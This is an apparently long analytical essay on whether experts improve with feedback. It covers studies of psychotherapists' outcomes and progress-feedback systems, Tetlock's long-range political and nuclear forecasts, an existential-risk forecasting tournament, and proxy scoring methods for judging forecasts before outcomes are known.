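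The point about diagnosis is fair, since a therapist could diagnose poorly and still help people. But the broader definition is less useful for finding out whether therapists learn from experience, because a therapist can gain reputation and confidence for thirty years without helping patients any more than before.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues avoided both problems in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* by following the same therapists over time and measuring how their patients did. They used records from the counselling centre of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapists had free appointments, so experienced therapists were unlikely to get much harder cases.

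Therapy worked about as well as it does in clinical trials, with the average patient improving by 0.94 standard deviations. But therapists did not get better results as they gained experience. For each additional year of experience, their patients' average improvement fell by 0.012 standard deviations, equivalent to one fewer success among 148 patients. This tiny decline remained after Goldberg and colleagues allowed for the severity of patients' problems, the length of treatment and the therapist's caseload. Therapists did become slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session. In 2022, Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis and found largely no association between experience and outcomes.

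Some therapists may have improved. The trend was upward for 67 of the 170 therapists, but half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, so chance would produce many upward trends. Goldberg and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for this, implies a standard deviation of about 0.017 a year in therapists' true rates of change. If those rates follow a normal curve, about a quarter of the therapists were really improving.

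These therapists could look at their patients' scores whenever they liked, so lack of outcome data cannot explain why they did not improve. Tracey and colleagues accept that feedback is necessary but not sufficient.

The scores may also have been much more informative about patients than about therapists. Differences between therapists explained only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. A therapist who was one standard deviation better than average would therefore need about 620 patients to show it, as many cases as an investor who is right 55% of the time would need. The busiest therapist in the study had 360. Therapists would have to detect even smaller differences to learn which of their habits helped.

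### Giving therapists their patients' scores

Patients' scores can still be useful during treatment, because therapists are bad at noticing when treatment is failing. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which therapists predicted which of their 550 patients would end up worse than they began. They named three, but 40 got worse. Their prediction was also far below the known rate of deterioration at their own practice.

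A progress feedback system regularly gives the therapist the patient's answers to a standard questionnaire. More advanced systems compare the patient with earlier patients who started in a similar state, and warn the therapist if the patient is doing much worse than expected. Some then suggest what to look into, such as the patient's motivation or relationship with the therapist.

The largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% range from 0.10 to 0.20. This means a randomly chosen patient whose therapist gets feedback has about a 54% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen one whose therapist does not. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment* (Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, 2022) found almost the same overall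 effect, 0.14, in 39 studies.

The two analyses differ more on patients who were not progressing as expected. For these patients, the effect of feedback was 0.17 in the larger analysis and 0.29 in Rognstad's. In two meta-analyses, the effect was between 0.35 and 0.49 when therapists also received tools for working out what was wrong. But those figures combine the effects of the feedback and the tools, so they do not measure the effect of feedback alone.

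Even the small overall effect may be partly an artefact. Most studies measured success with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback, and patients who know that their therapist is watching their scores may answer differently. On the other hand, many therapists ignored the feedback, which would make it look less useful than it is. In a 2011 trial, a third of the clinicians never opened a report. Feedback also seems to do little for people with very severe disorders, and in some studies may have harmed them.

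### Helping this patient or learning for the next

A therapist who sees a warning and adjusts the treatment may help the patient without becoming better at therapy, just as drivers who follow satellite navigation may not learn the route. To test for lasting skill, researchers could give some therapists feedback for a year, then withdraw it and compare their new patients with those of therapists who had never received it.

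Many feedback trials cannot detect such learning. If the same therapist treats some patients with feedback and others without, anything the therapist learns will help both groups, and the difference between them will measure only how much feedback helps with the current case. Assigning each therapist to only one condition avoids this problem, as in the British trial that Delgadillo, Nissen-Lie and De Jong (2025) analysed in *An examination of therapists’ professional characteristics as moderators*. But the therapists who get feedback still have it when researchers measure their results, so those results cannot separate what the therapists have learned from the immediate help feedback gives them.

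Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022), in *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, combined six trials covering 131 therapists and 4,549 patients, and found that feedback also reduced the differences in effectiveness between therapists by about 18%. Weaker therapists may have learned from the feedback, or its warnings may only have alerted them to problems that stronger therapists would have noticed anyway.

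In one trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists estimated at the first, fifth and tenth sessions how likely each patient was to improve. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic throughout. Those who received warnings and practical tools had become less optimistic by the tenth session. They had usefully adjusted their view of a particular patient, but a lasting lesson would also make them more realistic at the first session with the next patient.

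Brown, Cazauvieilh and Simon (2021), in *Clinician Engagement in Feedback Informed Care and Patient Outcomes*, looked for improvement over time among 615 clinicians who used an online feedback system. Their patients' average improvement rose from 0.86 standard deviations in a two-year baseline period to 0.90 in the following year. Clinicians who logged in more often in that later year tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.15, and conscientious clinicians may both log in more and work harder in other ways. Logins during the baseline period did not predict how well patients did later, though they should have if looking at the scores had built lasting skill. The pattern fits better with feedback that helps while clinicians are using it.

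The best evidence that therapists can improve comes from one agency. In the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg and two colleagues compare it with the university counselling centre. Both routinely measured patients' progress, but at the agency supervisors also went through the scores with therapists, and an outside consultant met staff every two weeks to discuss patients who were not improving and specific skills to practise. Outcomes at the agency improved slightly over time, both overall and for individual therapists, and the agency's improvement did not seem to come from hiring better therapists or losing weaker ones.

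The two clinics differed in supervision, training and culture, and probably in their patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these. But it suggests that outcome data is more useful when someone helps the therapist work out what to change. James, Saxon and Barkham (2024), in *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service*, describe a similar case in England's National Health Service. Managers first changed how a service worked, then gave each practitioner individual feedback and help with practising skills. Patients' results improved and practitioners became more alike. Because the changes came one after another in a single service, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback.

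## Forecasting politics and technology years ahead

Therapists can look at a patient's scores every week, but someone who starts making 25-year forecasts of world politics at 30 will be 55 when the first results arrive. By 65, they will have results only for the forecasts they made before they turned 40.

They can collect more results by asking the same question about many countries at once, but a single event may determine many of the answers. Anyone forecasting Eastern European politics in 1988 was largely forecasting what the Soviet Union would do. By the formula for overlapping bets, 40 countries whose results have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

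### Tetlock's first study

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying political forecasts in 1984, when American specialists were arguing about the Soviet Union. Many liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line would make Soviet leaders more repressive, while many conservatives thought the system could not change. As Tetlock recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but both soon had an explanation for them. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have forced it anyway. Hardly anyone concluded that they had been wrong, even though the outcome was clear within a few years.

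Tetlock therefore asked experts to state probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes the design. Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their specialty and two outside it. For each country, they answered about 17 questions on topics such as economic growth, defence spending and which party would hold power. They usually divided the probability among three outcomes, such as growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. The study covered about 60 countries and produced more than 80,000 forecasts.

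Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. When experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. They also did little better in their own field than outsiders did. The table converts the scores that Open Philanthropy quotes from the book into more familiar terms.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes that forecasters predicted |
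|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for the experts' failure to outdo newspaper readers. They argued that historical developments were too complex to forecast and that "the task is simply impossible." They asked their readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could say how.

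The study's results do not justify such a strong conclusion. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, and both groups predicted some of the variation in outcomes. Experts may fail to beat well-informed outsiders because the useful information is in the newspapers. The study also did not test very long forecasts, since only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005. The thought experiment shows that chance can change the course of history, but some outcomes may be hard to change. In 1988, for example, a forecaster could predict that Iceland would not build a nuclear weapon, even without knowing who its future leaders would be.

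Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy points out that the decline was smaller than this phrase may suggest, as the table shows.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that came due by 2022

Tetlock also collected forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, which he and three colleagues scored in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Another 34 made forecasts in 1997, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes and secession.

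Each group estimated the chance that the countries or other entities on a list of 21 would openly become nuclear powers, which required a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen countries where change was plausible but not likely. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) ended in change over 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) did.

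When change is rare, a forecaster can get a good Brier score without knowing anything about particular countries. If a share p of the countries will change, someone who always says 0% scores p on average, and someone who gives every country the probability p scores p(1 − p). At 12% these scores are 0.12 and about 0.11, both far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A good score is evidence of skill only if it beats these simple rules. The second rule is a demanding standard because it requires knowing p, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997.

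| Question and horizon | Share that changed | Brier score from always giving that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
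| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, nuclear specialists' forecasts had half the error of the base-rate rule, while generalists' forecasts had a fifth less error than the rule. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and both groups beat the rule by about a third over five years but by only about an eighth over 25.

Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Their success with the countries that did build weapons therefore did not come simply from exaggerating the danger everywhere. The published averages and standard deviations imply that about half of the specialists' advantage came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and the other half from giving lower probabilities to the other countries.

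This is still a small study of one stretch of history. The main statistical test treats 126 average scores as separate results, but they come from 42 questions, each at three overlapping horizons. Pakistan's test in 1998, for example, settled the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997 together. The answer scale went up in steps of ten points, so people who thought a risk was closer to zero than to 10% had to enter zero. As a result, 65% of all forecasts were zero.

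As they looked further ahead, the forecasters' error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The error of the base-rate rule rose by 0.08 between five and 25 years in both cases, so the difference lies in what the forecasters knew rather than in how often borders changed. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines faster on subjects where expertise gives no advantage at short range. That is plausible, but they compared only two subjects.

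Nuclear specialists may have had better theories to work with, since the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. A few questions may have been enough to forecast which countries would get the bomb: whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or outside pressure could stop it. In 1997, one forecaster expected trouble in South Asia and wrote that "North Korea is 5 to 10 years away", and North Korea carried out its first test nine years later.

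The specialists could not have learned this from the results of earlier 25-year forecasts, because in 1988 nuclear weapons had existed for only 43 years. Their judgements were fairly accurate even though they spent only about a minute on each country. But they probably relied on knowledge they could explain, gained from engineering and the histories of particular weapons programmes. Their case resembles that of the fund managers who did well in industries where they had once worked.

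### Adding up risk and judging events that did not happen

A long-range forecast also has to allow for the extra time in which an event can happen. A forecaster who expects a 10% risk in each five-year period should say 1 − 0.9² = 19% for ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% for 25. Forecasters came closer to this rule than to adding the risks together. But most of those who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their figures too little for longer periods, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first answer. Nuclear specialists followed the rule most closely. Forecasters can check for this error immediately, although consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

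The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. Specialists put it at 5% and generalists at 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. But a peaceful decade had a 95% chance if the specialists were right and an 87% chance if the generalists were, so it should raise the odds in favour of the specialists by only 9%. If a war had broken out, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that no one can tell from one run of history whether the true risk was substantial or tiny.

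### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Open Philanthropy looked for a quicker way to learn about long-range forecasting by checking predictions made decades ago, but found that it could learn little from them. Some were clear enough to grade, such as one from 1972 that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when it actually reached about 370. Others were too vague. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't define "reliable". Another from that year, of a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

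Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers Open Philanthropy hired to grade such forecasts found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

The graders also had to decide what each forecast meant. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990, fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%. The graders marked it wrong because they read it as a prediction of when the share would first reach about 55%, which had happened in 1985. They marked another forecast as 13 years off because the space antennas it expected in 1985 were already in place in 1972.

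Most of the old forecasters did not state how confident they were. Open Philanthropy repeats a story that in 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Similarly, when an investor writes that a company has excellent long-term prospects, anyone who reads the note ten years later, including the investor, will struggle to tell what odds were meant.

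Without a comparison, graders also cannot tell whether the successful forecasts were difficult. A forecaster could be right every time by predicting only that the world's population will stay above five billion. Many old exercises gave people little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check the answers. Open Philanthropy found that the organisations that ran or funded even the best-known exercises did not check the forecasts.

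### Four months of argument about the end of the world

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began funding large forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, identified unusually accurate people whom it called superforecasters. Most of their questions had answers within a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, recruited superforecasters and subject experts to forecast much more distant dangers.

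The tournament had 169 participants and lasted from June to October. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses its forecasts, participants first answered alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type. Later they saw other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their answers. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

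In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe was defined as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war.

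Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, because each side should have learned something from a well-informed opponent. They think people may instead have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when any embarrassing results were further off. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

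That pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The format may have contributed too. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants recalled hasty notes and waits of more than a week for replies. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about these risks.

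The institute also surveyed the public, and people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Participants in the tournament had thought about these numbers far more, so wording probably affected them less, but nobody has had practice at telling a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

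The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI and expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters were further off on AI, and the experts were further off on climate technology.

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
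| Progress on four AI tests, including the Olympiad | Faster than most expected | 9.7% chance on average | 24.6% chance on average |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

The AI results support the experts' view of how fast AI would improve. They are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be, because all four resulted from the same general progress in AI. They also concern what AI can do, which someone could have predicted correctly while being wrong about whether it will cause a disaster.

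Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. As with the nuclear and border questions, many of the events were unlikely or the quantities moved slowly, and such rules do well in those conditions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

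The institute then checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks. So the first results give little reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or vice versa.

### Whether skill over months carries over to decades

If good short-range forecasters are also good at long range, people can use prompt results to choose whom to trust about distant events. How far this works depends on the correlation ρ between the two skills. If a forecaster is x standard deviations better than average at short-range questions, their expected advantage at long range is

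ρ × x.

If short-range and long-range forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.2, a forecaster two standard deviations above average at short range would have an expected long-range advantage of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 if the correlation were 0.8. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because measured short-range skill is partly luck.

There are reasons to expect short-range accuracy to correlate positively with long-range accuracy. Forecasting well at any range requires looking up how often similar things have happened and avoiding too much certainty. Open Philanthropy cites unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project in which superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before. Ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at 375 days. If superforecasters' accuracy kept falling this slowly, some of it might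 last for many years, but eight months is a very short period from which to project 25 years.

The nuclear specialists are better evidence, because their advantage lasted for the whole 25 years. This is partly due to the scoring, since a correct forecast of Pakistan's early test improved their results at every horizon. The specialists also knew a lot about one subject, whereas superforecasters are identified by their accuracy across many. So the study supports trusting people who know a slowly changing problem more than it supports trusting good forecasters in general.

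Statistical models can give sensible long-range forecast ranges for some quantities. Lunsford and West, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on ten economic variables from many countries. For variables that tend to return to a stable average, a very simple model was reasonably well calibrated at both 10 and 25 years. A person who knows the history of such a variable could do something similar without waiting 25 years for feedback. However, good calibration may only mean that the range is wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

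The main argument against transfer is that different horizons may call for different habits. The economists Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts in 89 countries and found that forecasters revised their forecasts too little for horizons of a year or less, but too much for horizons of two years or more. Suppose bad news should lower a forecast of next year's growth by 1 point and a forecast for three years ahead by 0.2 points, and a forecaster lowers both by 0.6. They will learn from next year's results to react more strongly, but applying that lesson to the three-year forecast would make that forecast worse.

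Long-term and near-term forecasting may also compete for analysts' effort. *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* found that analysts were less accurate about near-term earnings when they also forecast further ahead, though the effect was weaker for those with more forecasting experience. This finding doesn't show who was most accurate in the long run, but choosing analysts only by their near-term results could exclude some who put their effort into long-term forecasts.

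A forecaster can also build an excellent short-term record by dismissing rare events, as the nuclear war forecasts illustrate. Like the fund that sells insurance against crashes, such a forecaster looks skilled until the event happens.

Supporters of transfer could reply, as Tetlock and colleagues argue, that giving a good record no weight means being certain that the future has broken completely with the past. That is a fair reason to give the record some weight, but not to treat someone who is good at forecasting next year's elections as an authority on 2050.

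The tournament has not yet settled the matter, because it compared short-run accuracy with long-run beliefs, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate. A zero correlation between them could occur whether skill carries over well or not at all. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted its finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. Where the two groups made the same prediction, the outcome cannot favour either of them. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

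The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. That will test transfer more directly. But if AI keeps advancing quickly, people who always expect it to will score well in both 2024 and 2030, and the two sets of scores will be highly correlated. The correlation could reflect one correct belief about AI, which might no longer hold by 2050, rather than a general ability to forecast. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether people who did well on AI questions in the first round also do well in 2030 on subjects such as disease and climate.

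## Scoring judgements before the final outcome is known

A score given in 2050 can't help anyone decide whose forecasts to trust in 2030. Several researchers have therefore tried scoring forecasts against a proxy, something observable earlier that stands in for the final outcome. The proxy might be a later forecast by a well-informed group, the answer to a related question that resolves sooner or, for an investment, next year's sales. This speeds up feedback only if people who do well by the proxy also tend to do well by the final outcome.

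### Why a later consensus can replace the outcome

Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a new drug will win approval within ten years. A says 70% and B says 50%. Two years later, after the first trial results, a panel that has seen all the evidence puts the chance at 65%.

Let p be an early forecast, m the later consensus, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the drug wins approval and 0 if it does not. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

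(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Assume that m is the correct expected value of y given everything known by then, including the early forecasts. The outcome then equals m on average, so the middle part averages zero. The last part averages m(1 − m), which gives

expected Brier score = (p − m)² + m(1 − m).

The second term does not depend on p, so it is the same for every earlier forecaster. Averaging over everything the panel might have learned shows that, in general, a forecast's expected Brier score is its expected squared distance from the later consensus plus a term that all the forecasters share. Comparing A with B therefore requires only their distances from m.

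| | A (70%) | B (50%) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the 65% consensus | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.02 |
| Final score if the drug is approved | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Final score if it is not | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |

A leads by 0.02 as soon as the panel reports. The final result will put A ahead by 0.16, with probability 0.65, or B ahead by 0.24, with probability 0.35, so A's expected lead is 0.65 × 0.16 − 0.35 × 0.24 = 0.02. Scoring against the consensus gives this expected lead eight years before the final result and leaves out the luck in that result.

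Leaving out luck also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose A and B give the same two forecasts on many independent questions, and the later consensus averages 65% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the standard used earlier for track records, showing that A is better would take about 580 final outcomes, but only about 25 correct consensus forecasts.

*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes simulations in which a crowd's combined forecast measured skill more reliably than the outcomes did. A consensus can therefore be useful even after the outcome is known. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who rightly said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.90, while someone who said 50% gets a better 0.25. *WOMAC* (2025) proposes a scoring method for such cases. It uses past outcomes to learn how best to combine the experts' forecasts,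 then scores each expert against the combined forecast.

### When the consensus is wrong

Now suppose the panel is too pessimistic and says 55% when the evidence supports 65%. B is 5 points from the consensus and A is 15 points away, so B leads by 0.02, although A still has the better expected final score. In general, if the consensus is too high by b, A's measured lead changes by

2b × (A's forecast − B's forecast).

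Here b is −0.1 and the forecasts differ by 0.2, so A's lead falls by 0.04. If the panel is always too pessimistic, adding more questions will not correct this.

The derivation also fails if A knows something that the panel never learns. This is a serious problem for investors if next year's share price is used as the later consensus, because an investor who buys an underpriced share is betting that the consensus is wrong and may stay wrong for years.

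Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, proved that scoring people by their squared distance from a proxy encourages honest forecasts only if the proxy equals the true probability on average. They then tested a proxy made from forecasters' own answers, using 426 people and 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. A plain average tends to be too cautious, because each person has only some of the evidence. If a is the average forecast, they used

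a² / (a² + (1 − a)²),

which turns an average of 70% into 84%. Scores against this proxy predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against real outcomes did. The proxy worked well even though the test used only forecasts from the first week of each question. But the crowd was forecasting elections and similar events, on which it was fairly accurate. A crowd forecasting something it does not understand would provide a much worse proxy.

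### Using open and closed questions together

Forecasting tournaments normally rank people only on questions that have been resolved. If 10 of 100 questions have been resolved, the ranking ignores every forecast on the other 90. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposes using all the forecasts. Those on resolved questions get their ordinary score, and those on open questions get a proxy score based on the crowd's forecasts.

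*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews the results of full accuracy scoring. Atanasov and colleagues applied the method to data from two past tournaments and tested, at each point, how well it predicted people's scores after all questions had closed. It predicted those scores better than people's record on closed questions alone, though its advantage shrank as more questions closed.

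In one of the two tournaments, the proxy scores alone predicted final scores extremely well, and for much of the time they did so better than the record on closed questions, but in the other they barely predicted final scores. Lehmann points out that the paper does not explain this difference, so an organiser cannot tell in advance how much time the method will save.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, describe the usual way of finding superforecasters as asking thousands of people at least 100 questions, waiting for the outcomes and selecting the top 2%. This takes six to nine months, so scoring people against the crowd's forecasts instead of the outcomes can save months at most. It could save years on ten-year questions, but only if the crowd's forecasts are reliable over ten years, which short tournaments cannot show.

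### Predicting another group's forecast

Some questions, such as how many deaths a policy prevented, never get an answer, and others won't be answered for a very long time. For both kinds, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to research the question and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

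Forecasters could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them give the same answer, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, only the careful answer makes sense. The method therefore depends on forecasters trusting each other to be conscientious, and on careful people reaching similar conclusions.

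Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all of which would be resolved within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third group, prize winners were chosen by lottery.

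| Group | Median error compared with the third group's average (standard deviations) | Median time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 |
| Prizes drawn by lot | −0.34 | 37 |

The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both had lower errors than the third. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave around their central forecasts, those who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than those who predicted outcomes.

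Lehmann objects that the experiment did not quite follow the proposed method. Participants were predicting people they had reason to think were much better than themselves, not another group like their own. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a respected panel can motivate people to try, but weaker evidence that two groups with no access to the truth will keep each other honest.

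In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. According to Lehmann, the teams' medians were fairly similar. But the method rewards agreement, so this similarity is not good evidence that the estimates were right.

### Agreement with other judges

A simpler approach is to measure how often a person's judgements match other people's. In 2019 Kurvers and colleagues showed that this can identify accurate judges when decisions have only two options, such as whether a scan shows cancer. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that the approach can also be applied to probability forecasts if they are first sorted into categories.

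Suppose a judge is right with probability a, another judge is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + a(2c − 1).

If the other judge is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with that judge in 62% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. More accurate people agree more often only when the other judge is right more than half the time. If the other judge is usually wrong, more accurate people will agree less often.

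The method also assumes that judges do not share mistakes. If most doctors in a hospital learned the same faulty rule, a doctor who follows it will match the others and look skilled. Researchers can test for this by comparing agreement with accuracy on cases where the correct answer is known. Kurvers and colleagues did so with diagnoses of breast and skin cancer and with political forecasts, and found that people who agreed more with others were more accurate.

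Agreement between managers would be a very weak measure of who is good at picking shares. The earlier estimate for professional fund managers implied that about 51.5% of their purchases beat the rest of the portfolio. With c at 0.515, raising a manager's own accuracy from 50% to 55% increases their expected agreement with another manager by only 0.15 percentage points. *Stocks through a Looking Glass* is more hopeful and builds a measure of investment quality on the idea that only skilled managers will act alike given the same information. But fashion can also make managers act alike, and its effect could easily be larger than 0.15 percentage points.

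### Early questions that bear on later ones

Forecasters can look for earlier events that would make a distant outcome more or less likely. To build a conditional question tree, experts start with a question about the distant outcome and suggest an earlier event whose result would change their forecast. They estimate the probability of the distant outcome if the event happens and if it does not, and can then repeat this along each branch.

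Suppose someone gives a distant outcome a 30% chance and thinks an early event is equally likely to happen or not. If the event would raise their forecast to 50% and its absence would lower it to 10%, learning whether it happened should improve their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. Learning about an equally likely event that would move the forecast only to 32% or 28% should improve the score by just 0.0004. The first event is a hundred times as informative, although both might be equally interesting.

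The method depends on the conditional probabilities being right. Once the early event is settled, researchers can check whether people change their forecasts as they said they would, but this does not show that the change was correct. The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees to find informative questions about the risks of AI, judging how informative they were from forecasters' own conditional probabilities. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests also asking forecasters to predict which questions others will find informative, which would reward people for finding good questions before the distant outcome is known.

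It is also easy to mistake a conditional probability for the effect of an action. Karger and colleagues point out that deaths might be higher in worlds where a government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. For the same reason, companies that cut their dividends may do badly afterwards even if the cut helps.

The surrogate index uses past data instead of experts' conditional probabilities. The economist Susan Athey and three colleagues developed it to estimate the long-term effects of programmes such as job training. A researcher first estimates how long-term results depended on several early measures, using data on people whose long-term results are known. The researcher then applies that relationship to new participants' early measures to calculate their expected long-term results.

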